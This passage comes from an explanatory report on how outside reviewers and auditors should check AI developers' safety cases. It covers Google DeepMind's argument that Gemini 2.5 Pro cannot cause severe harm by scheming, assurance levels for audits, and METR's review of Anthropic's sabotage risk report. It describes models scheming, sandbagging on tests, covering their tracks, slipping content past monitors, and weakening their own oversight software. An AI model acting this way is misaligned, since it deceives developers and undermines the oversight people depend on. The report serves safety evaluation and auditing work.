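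Sammarco and Fries sort the shortcomings into missing, insufficient and inappropriate evidence, and the same categories would apply to an AI safety case. If the coding company had no access logs, evidence would be missing. A miss rate for single attempts is insufficient evidence for a claim about six months of use. An exercise with crude sabotage is inappropriate evidence about a model that could carry out subtle sabotage.

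The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, also separates checks on the product from checks on the process. A paper from the conference organiser IQPC explains that a "confirmation review" checks selected work products, such as design documents, while a "functional safety audit" checks whether the company has implemented the required safety processes. According to *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018), people from a different department or organisation must carry out these checks.

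For self-driving vehicles, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, comes closest to a standard for reviewing safety cases. Assessors mainly check whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. The case must cover the "item": the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety. This can include infrastructure, services and support processes that engineers would not normally count as part of a vehicle, according to the text on GlobalSpec. For the coding model, the item would include the code reviewers, their workload and the permissions system.

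UL 4600 also has limits that matter for AI. It sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for safety, according to UL's summary. It requires a security plan but leaves most of information security to other standards, which would be a serious gap for a model whose weights somebody could steal. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* notes that the independent assessor may be an employee of the company.

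Evidence about process cannot replace tests either. A company can keep excellent records of a code review system that misses subtle sabotage.

### Checking whether a company follows its own rules

Homewood and colleagues, several of whom work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, give the most detailed plan for examining a developer's processes. Their "compliance review" checks whether the developer follows its safety framework, and they leave the quality of the framework to a separate "adequacy review".

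They divide the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company means to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and observation of daily work, show whether people follow the procedures. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the models themselves. For each of six questions about a review, the paper offers three levels of ambition:

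| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| What do they consult? | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
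| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result publicly, and a summary privately to key stakeholders | A summary publicly, and detailed results privately |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to any activity | Some activities wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some activities wait until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

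The minimalist version offers very little assurance. An accounting firm could read the organisation charts and board minutes, and the company could announce that a review had taken place without giving the result. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural sources alone may not reveal whether staff have drifted from the company's policy. They present both this version and the more ambitious one as realistic starts for a company's first review. The choices also affect each other. For example, an AI evaluation firm adds little if it may read only board minutes.

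The lists of controls turn vague promises into specific steps that a reviewer can check. In the paper's example, a company wants its safety case to remain accurate after it releases a model. It could appoint two people to monitor the case, review its threat model every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of such controls. Passing these tests is useful evidence that safeguards operate as the safety case describes, but a company could still pass them with a safety case that ignored the effect of 50 attempts.

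### A minimum list of duties

Together, these sources support a list of nine possible duties, with broad agreement on the first five.

| Duty of the reviewer | Where the sources stand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the review covered, what it left out and why | Brundage and colleagues require it; Sammarco and Fries require a description of scope; the Frontier Model Forum wants limitations made clear | Agreed |
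| 2. Trace the argument from the evidence to the top-level claim, and list unsupported claims | Central to the Frontier Model Forum's holistic review and to Sammarco and Fries; outside a compliance review | Agreed for safety reviews |
| 3. Check that the tests measure what the argument needs | Brundage and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both include it | Agreed |
| 4. Check that the tested system matches the one in use | Brundage and colleagues require it; Sammarco and Fries tie each assessment to a particular system and use | Agreed |
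| 5. Check that staff follow the procedures on which the case relies | Homewood and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues and Sammarco and Fries include it; the Frontier Model Forum's report does not cover wider auditing | Mostly agreed |
| 6. Repeat or witness some of the developer's tests | Sammarco and Fries have the assessor select and witness tests; the Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating them where feasible | Agreed in principle, extent disputed |
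| 7. Test the main claims by the reviewer's own methods | Brundage and colleagues want auditors free to choose their methods; the Frontier Model Forum leaves the mix of methods to developers | Disputed |
| 8. Judge whether the company's safety framework is adequate | Brundage and colleagues compare practices with law and best practice; Homewood and colleagues leave adequacy to a separate review | Disputed |
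| 9. Examine the whole company | Brundage and colleagues favour it; the Frontier Model Forum concentrates on models and their safeguards | Disputed |

The agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the papers led by Brundage and Homewood share at least five authors, including Brundage and Homewood. The disagreements match commercial interests. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these would get more work from a wider scope. The Forum's members are the companies that would pay for that work.

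The first six duties are a reasonable minimum. A reviewer who skipped any of them could endorse a safety case whose argument failed, whose tests measured the wrong thing, or whose safeguards were documented but mostly not in effect.

For the disputed duties, how far they should extend matters more than whether reviewers should have them at all. Reviewers should use their own methods at least on the results that decide the safety case, such as the miss rate in the coding example. They should also say whether the company has justified its danger thresholds.

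On the ninth duty, UL 4600's concept of the "item" offers a compromise. The reviewer would examine whatever the top-level claim depends on, anywhere in the company. For the coding model, that means the code reviewers' workload and the permissions system but not the security of customer billing. For the claim about biological weapons, it means the security of the model's weights. This is narrower than an audit of the whole company, and it gives the reviewer a reason for each request, which the company can dispute if it disagrees. It would miss dangers unrelated to the claim, so an occasional company-wide audit would still be worthwhile.

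### Would a fixed list freeze immature methods?

Methods for evaluating AI are new, and a rule that required specific methods now could do harm. Brundage and colleagues point out that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They also cite Goodhart's Law, the observation that people who must meet a target learn to satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose. If a regulator required every company to run an exercise with 200 planted changes of a set type, companies could train their code reviewers to spot that type and learn little about real sabotage.

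A list of questions need not have this effect. Brundage and colleagues recommend "durable goals but evolving practices", and UL 4600 shows that a detailed standard can work this way. It is 281 pages long, but Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, described its contents to Mobility Engineering as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions, from lightning strikes to black tyre treads on fresh black tarmac. Companies need to address only the questions that matter for their vehicle. They must keep a log of hazards, for example, but UL accepts any reasonable method of finding them. The nine duties above similarly require a reviewer to check whether a test measures the right thing, but leave the method of checking open.

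This freedom means that two reviewers may answer the same question with very different amounts of care. Cybersecurity certification for US defence contractors already has this problem. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (2026) cites earlier research finding that assessors often rely on their own judgement rather than a standard method to decide which evidence to sample.

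A more rigid format solves only part of the problem. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) converts an international standard for managing AI into 159 audit questions, one for each requirement that an assessor can check separately. The assessor records the evidence and how far the company meets each requirement, and fixed rules determine the result. The calculation is consistent, but two assessors who judged the same evidence differently would still get different results.

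Requiring reviewers to explain their methods would help more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work, and suggest that auditors register their test plans before seeing results. They also propose measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement on one of the nine duties would be a good reason to standardise the method for it, but until then there is little basis for choosing a standard method.

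A list can also become outdated because it omits a question. The current text of UL 4600 on ANSI's website calls its requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient", and says design teams are expected to add hazards of their own. UL planned to revise the standard about once a year. A list for frontier AI would probably need revising more often, since major models are released every few months.

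## How a reviewer tests the argument: the outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In April 2026 Barrett and colleagues published a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They recorded each step, what they found and, in places, whether the step was worth the time, so the review is a useful guide to method even where its criticisms are open to dispute.

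### Google DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They made an inability argument about two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the argument has two premises:

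1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

The argument's premises are that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and that at least one of the two is absent. The conclusion that there will be no severe harm follows logically, so a critic has to dispute a premise or show that its terms are too vague to test.

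To support the claim that harm requires both capabilities, Phuong and colleagues considered how a model inside the company might sabotage code, research or decisions. They then compared the model with a human employee, and reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

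The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one capability rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a later model, describes some of them. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and must resolve as many tickets as possible. Breaking the rules saves time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so a model scores best by working out when it can break the rules without being penalised. In one awareness test, the model's settings limit how much it can write at a time, and it can finish the task only by noticing the limit and changing the settings.

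Phuong and colleagues concluded from the results that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues praised them for stating an explicit argument, naming some of its weaknesses and publishing the tests, which gave outsiders more to examine than most developers had provided.

### Who reviewed it, and how

Between them, the six reviewers knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the team relied on public documents.

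The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The developer must justify every step of the argument.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, which reduced the risk of groupthink. About six weeks of structured analysis followed. Many of the problems in the final review were already on the initial lists, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of them. Barrett and colleagues note that, had they been in close contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material instead of spending time reconstructing it themselves. An experienced team working with a cooperative developer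 could therefore probably deliver its first objections in much less than the four person-months this review took.

### Pinning down the claim

#### Purpose and scope

The team began its structured work by asking which decision the safety case supported, but could not tell. Members listed 14 possible purposes, from justifying a deployment to heading off regulation. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, which suggests it had some role in deployment. But in April, a month before the paper appeared, Fortune (2025) was already reporting on the model's release. The published paper came too late to inform that release, although the same test results may have informed it.

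The case also did not make clear which risks it covered. Google DeepMind (2025) had named four main areas of risk from advanced AI: misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. The scheming case appeared to address only misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether it was also meant to cover a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from an honest mistake.

#### The safety property

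The paper did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere Google DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to say what scale of harm its case covers. They set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based this on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for security risks.

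The wording of the top-level claim was another problem. In the summary diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text argues only that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately chosen the broader wording because it assumed oversight would block every other route. They recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about those routes. Narrowing the claim would take one sentence, but the case would then offer no assurance about a misaligned model that caused harm openly or by accident.

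#### The system and its setting

A reviewer also needs to know what "the model" includes. An AI system in use has software that assembles its prompts, stores its memory and gives it tools, along with monitors and people who approve its actions. The published case did not say which of these it covered, so Barrett and colleagues described the system themselves as eleven components, from the person who sets a task to the staff who respond to incidents. They concluded that Google DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model at the centre.

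That somewhat overstates the gap, because the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to configuration files and sometimes its own code. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also reports using supporting software that helped the model reason and reflect. But the published case did not show that these test setups matched the tools, permissions and monitors that staff used.

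The case applied to "internal deployment", and the team could not tell whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Gmail. A model that could alter code in those products would have far more opportunity to cause harm than one confined to a research group. The paper also did not specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks or under what supervision.

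#### How long the case holds

Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and had no measurable test. They also pointed out that Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people believe make an assistant more useful, but they could also help it deceive. A case of this kind should therefore state what behaviour or change to the system would invalidate it.

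Later findings support the reviewers only in part. In November 2025 Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro performed broadly like the Gemini 2.5 models on these tests, solving 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. But *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models. A company that relied only on the original tests to decide when its safety case had expired could have missed that change.

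### The reviewers' own routes to harm

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's account, so that its assumptions don't limit their search. The team developed four routes and compared what each would require of the model:

| Route to severe harm | Must the model be misaligned? | Stealth and awareness needed | How plausible the team found it |
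|---|---|---|---|
| A model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits the weakness | Yes | Awareness probably; stealth helps | Low to moderate, and rising |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand or control their own systems | No | Neither | High without strong oversight |
| A misaligned model acts directly | Yes | Less than the safety case assumes | From low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
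| An employee's mistake gives a model too much access | No | Both help, but neither is necessary | Moderate without extra defences |

The routes through over-reliance and employee error don't require scheming, so they contradict the broad claim in the diagram but not the narrower claim that most of the paper defends. The two routes that involve misalignment challenge the safety case more directly. The prompts, memory and documents that a company gives a model may supply much of the awareness it would otherwise have to develop itself, and software that links many small actions may make a harmful sequence harder to notice. A model could then cause harm with less ability of its own than the safety case treats as necessary.

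The team next rated the criticality of the case, meaning how much rigour it needs. Severity was high because the case concerns severe harm. Exposure was substantial even if only Google DeepMind used the model, and greater if all of Google did. Controllability was uncertain because a scheming model would try to hide what it was doing. Barrett and colleagues say a similar rating for cars or aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements, including quantified risk targets and several independent kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind had not published a criticality rating, risk targets, or a log of hazards with their causes and consequences.

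### Searching for defeaters

Two members then checked the logic of every element in the argument. Each took one branch, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's work. The published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which Phuong and colleagues had already raised. They had acknowledged, for example, that models act faster than people, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight and that their data on human performance were sparse and noisy. The reviewers complained that the company had identified these ten doubts without resolving them.

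The most important new defeaters concern the claim that harm requires both stealth and awareness. A model with awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, and one with stealth but no awareness might find everything it needed in its prompt. If either capability could be enough, the premise becomes H → (S ∨ A), and the developer has to show that the model lacks both rather than just one.

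Google DeepMind could reply that a model that can use deployment details from its prompt does have situational awareness, because the definition covers using such details as well as discovering them. The disagreement would then be partly about definitions. But on that reading, the company should test awareness by giving the model the information it would receive in real use.

Other findings concerned the form of the case. Google DeepMind had attached evidence directly to claims without explaining why it supported them, the same fault that Feakins and colleagues found in a published framework. For example, the case lacked a needed argument that the test tasks reflect the stealth required for real scheming, and this gap affects the conclusion. Some other departures from the method matter less. Barrett and colleagues criticise the use of an "or" in the argument partly because their guidance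 discourages it, but an argument with an "or" can be sound.

The reviewers recommend that the company, rather than named employees, be the author of a safety case used for deployment, to make criticism easier to give and accept. The company also takes responsibility for the deployment decision.

### Testing the theory

An argument can be logically valid and still rest on a false theory of how harm happens. The reviewers tested the stealth requirement by looking for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. They chose two:

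- **CrowdStrike, July 2024.** The security company distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- **Knight Capital, August 2012.** The trading firm deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, while the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update meets it. Both were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind's comparison concerned employees who set out to do damage. The CrowdStrike example still has some force, because a saboteur could submit the same faulty update and let colleagues take it for an honest error. That would depend more on access and a plausible mistake than on skilled concealment, but the saboteur would need to know in advance which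 mistake would get through and cause enormous damage. The case refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but it does not show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

The review also mentions the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised positions. This is probably a closer comparison because the trader deliberately evaded oversight, but Barrett and colleagues do not analyse it.

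The reviewers were more persuasive when they checked the sources behind the theory. The diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that human oversight prevents severe harm, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. For the claim that a model needs awareness to cause severe harm, the diagram cited expert consensus, and the paper cited two works. One supported the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but did not establish how much. The other also discussed failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in the way its developers reward it. The reviewers concluded that these works show that awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees, but do not establish "basic" awareness as the threshold for severe harm.

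### Weighing the test results

Two members examined how strongly the tests supported the conclusion. They used confirmation theory, which compares how likely a result is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that a model is incapable of stealth, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model then fails a stealth test. By Bayes' rule:

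new odds = old odds × (chance that an incapable model fails ÷ chance that a capable model fails)

An incapable model would fail 95 per cent of the time. A capable model might also fail, either because it deliberately holds back (sandbagging) or because the testers prompted it badly. If a capable model would fail 60 per cent of the time, the new odds are 4 × 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.3 to 1, and confidence that the model is incapable rises only from 80 to about 86 per cent. If a capable model would fail 5 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 76 to 1, and confidence rises to about 99 per cent.

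The model's score is the same in both calculations. The results differ only because of how well the testers ruled out other explanations for failure, and ruling out those explanations is becoming harder. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* predicts that the most capable models will realise increasingly often that they are being evaluated, which makes the tests less useful.

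The eleven awareness tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In nine of them, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file to finish the task. The reviewers estimated that the set contained about three distinct tests. With the invented figures of 95 and 60 per cent, confidence would rise from 80 to 99.8 per cent if the model failed eleven independent tests, but only to about 94 per cent if it failed three. Even three may be too high, since a model that held back on one test would probably hold back on the others.

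Barrett and colleagues found only two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to get prohibited content past an active monitor. The customer-support test was less informative because a model could also score badly through poor planning. In a test of whether models could steer people towards bad decisions, current models did so undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against the company's conclusion, though the test may measure persuasion more than stealth.

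The team rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Capability | Narrow claim | Support | Broad claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate | It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| Awareness | Current models do not reliably show the specific behaviours tested | Moderate | They lack the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

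The safety case needs the broad claims. The ratings depend on judgement, and the team gave no numerical estimates in its main findings because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. A director who read "weak" therefore could not tell whether it meant about 86 per cent, as in the example, or much less.

Weighing the evidence was also the step the team found least useful. The two members valued having to examine the evidence from several angles, but said the outputs "were not directly useful" and recommend the step only if time permits. It may be more useful than they suggest. Few readers need the formal method, but the distinction between failing these tasks and being unable to scheme in real use is one of the clearest findings in the review.

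### Residual doubt and the three counter-cases

Google DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that the company accepted the remaining risk. In their view, nobody could properly accept that risk, because the company had not estimated its size or explained why it was acceptable. They did not estimate overall confidence in the top-level claim, since an estimate would mean little while so many defeaters remained.

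The team then built three counter-cases, none of which tries to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause harm.

**The tests cannot support the claim.** This counter-case combines six arguments, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. The most troublesome is that a model with even modest awareness might deliberately fail a test of awareness, which is known as sandbagging. The company needs some other way to rule this out, and it offered none. Another argument is statistical. Safety engineers often require evidence that the chance of catastrophic failure is around one in a billion. To show this by testing alone with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. No developer could run that many realistic tests, so the objection applies to any frontier AI safety case that relies mainly on behavioural evidence, not just this one.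 It is a good reason to demand other kinds of evidence.

**Human oversight may be weaker than assumed.** The paper did not specify who would supervise the model, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. A model can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of it may share the same flaw. The people checking also get tired, face deadlines and come to trust a system that usually performs well. If the model helps to write the monitoring software, it may be able to sabotage its own oversight.

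This counter-case relates to a confusion that the team noticed on first reading but did not pursue. Google DeepMind presented an inability argument, yet the amount of stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. If the company halved its checks on AI-written code, the model's abilities would be unchanged, but less stealth would be enough to cause harm. The case is therefore partly a control argument, and the company has to show that its controls work. This is perhaps the most serious problem in the argument, because better tests of the model would not fix it.

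**Testing the product is not enough.** As with the code reviewers tested in a quiet week, a good result may not last if the company changes the model or managers weaken oversight. Barrett and colleagues add that the testing software might be faulty, and that staff might lack the training or the freedom to raise concerns. These are reasonable concerns about any developer, but the review contains no evidence that any of these problems had occurred at Google DeepMind.

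The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left the diagrams out to save space. Readers therefore cannot check those counter-cases as closely as the reviewers checked the original.

### How far to trust the review

Barrett and colleagues saw only public material, so when they report that a hazard log or a description of oversight is missing, they show only that Google DeepMind did not publish it. The company may have had one. Their finding that the published case does not justify its conclusion still stands, but it is weaker evidence about how carefully the company managed the risk.

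The reviewers also worked only from documents. The steps they list do not include running any of the tests, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) confirms that Google DeepMind made them public. The reviewers could not have recreated the company's internal systems, but they might have checked whether better prompting changed the results.

The reviewers' choice of method also calls for some caution, because Bloomfield helped create the standard they used to judge the case. Google DeepMind might reasonably dispute a criticism that rests only on that standard. But the most serious findings don't depend on it, such as that the harm is undefined, the comparison with employees is unsupported and the tests of awareness are narrow.

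The team also acknowledges that it judged the paper by standards for a deployment decision, although the paper may have been exploratory research. Researchers who publish new tests would not normally need to provide a hazard log. Google's framework of September 2025 supports reading the paper as research. It described the company's capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

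But Google DeepMind soon relied on the argument to assess a real model. In November 2025 outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's experts accepted that this could affect users but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. According to the same report, the company's approach to these capabilities still had no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

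On 17 April 2026, six days before the date on the review, Google revised its framework, which now includes a "tracked" capability level for stealth and situational awareness. This level is a threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches neither this level nor any other in the framework, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. Whatever the original paper's purpose, a similar argument that a model lacks these capabilities can now help to clear it for use, so the reviewers' stricter standard is appropriate.

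Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Its researchers have since worked on another gap that the review team noticed on first reading: the case considered whether a model *could* scheme but not whether it *would*. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when prompts encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. Such results could support an argument that a model is trustworthy, but they do not show how much stealth it would need to cause severe harm. The April framework does not specify this either. It sets the threshold where Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control",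 and the definition includes no test score that would show when a model had reached it.

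## What a reviewer must be allowed to see

Barrett and colleagues had only public documents, so they could not tell whether Google DeepMind lacked a hazard log or had one but had not published it. A reviewer with access to the company could have asked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using confidential material. Its accounts of that work are the best public record of what access adds to a review.

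### What each kind of access lets a reviewer check

A safety case contains claims about a model, its tests and the people who run both, and a reviewer needs different material to check each kind of claim.

| Access | What the reviewer can check | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted documents | Whether the public version leaves out something that changes the argument | The full list of systems the model can reach |
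| Raw test results | Whether a summary hides mistakes, missing data or favourable selection | All 200 planted changes, including the four that got through |
| The model as staff or customers use it | Whether the reviewer's own tests give similar results | New coding tasks that the company has not seen |
| The model without safeguards | What it could do if the safeguards failed | The model with its filters and refusals removed |
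| The model's full written reasoning | Whether it considered breaking rules or noticed that it was in a test | Its complete notes while writing a change, rather than a summary |
| Records of internal deployment | Whether the company uses the model as the case describes | Logs of urgent changes that skipped review |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures | Code reviewers' accounts of a busy week |
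| Time and computing power | Whether the first answers survive follow-up questions | Enough weeks to repeat the exercise with subtler sabotage |

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should at least be able to use the model through a programming interface with generous limits. For higher confidence, auditors may need the model's weights, a view of its internal activity, or permission to train a copy further. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting did not, and internal activity may help show whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to work in a test environment that the company can neither observe nor influence. A company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them, which would make the tests useless for the next audit.

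A reviewer who relies on a model's written reasoning also needs facts about how the model was trained. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a reviewer can search those steps for signs of bad intent. But if the developer penalised bad-looking reasoning during training, clean reasoning is weak evidence of good behaviour, and only the developer knows whether it did so.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

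Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with filters on or off and written reasoning visible; a few internal documents; some key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; staff ignoring written procedures; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
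| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; full safety cases; past incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
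| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; serious misstatements | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

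At the company with the coding model, an AAL-1 auditor would run some tests on the model and read the rule that every change goes to a human code reviewer. The auditor would mostly take the company's word that staff follow the rule. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat part of the sabotage exercise, read the log of exceptions and interview the code reviewers, and would probably discover that urgent changes skip review. The auditor would also compare the statistical behaviour of the tested model and the one engineers use, to confirm that they are the same model.

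Suppose a manager had set up an unrecorded copy of the model with wider permissions. An AAL-2 auditor might never learn of it. At AAL-3, the auditor would continuously monitor the company's computing use and could look for activity that the official records did not explain. At AAL-4, the auditor would not trust those records and would check them against evidence from the chips.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and better protection for secrets. They suggested early 2027 as a possible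 date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon.

AAL-4 is the hardest level to reach because the audit has to work even if a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty, and think governments might one day use it to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. The auditor would need chips that can prove what they have computed, cryptographic records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Even ordinary accounting for computing use is technically difficult today. Several audit teams, working independently of each other, would also need access to the whole company, and governments would probably have to take part.

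The scale describes how thoroughly an auditor checked, so a high level does not mean a company is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are very poor. Real reviews may also fit two levels, as METR's first review of Anthropic did. It included an unredacted safety argument and a staff interview, which belong mostly to AAL-2, but METR still had to trust the company on several important points.

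### The pilot review of October 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models or influencing decisions in a major government. It argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its actions during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

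METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, samples of raw data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. It also allowed Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4, to discuss what it had seen.

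#### A wrong answer on the checklist

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability, that it knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent, and that it had shared everything essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

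In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best evidence so far for letting reviewers ask questions. The company seems not to have known the correct answer, so a reviewer who received every existing document could still have missed it.

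Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is little evidence about a whole company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

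#### Judging the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it had cut from the published report. METR applied four tests:

1. **Scope.** What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. **Justification.** Are its public reasons for removing it sound?
3. **Balance.** Do the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
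4. **Materiality.** Do any of the cuts bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

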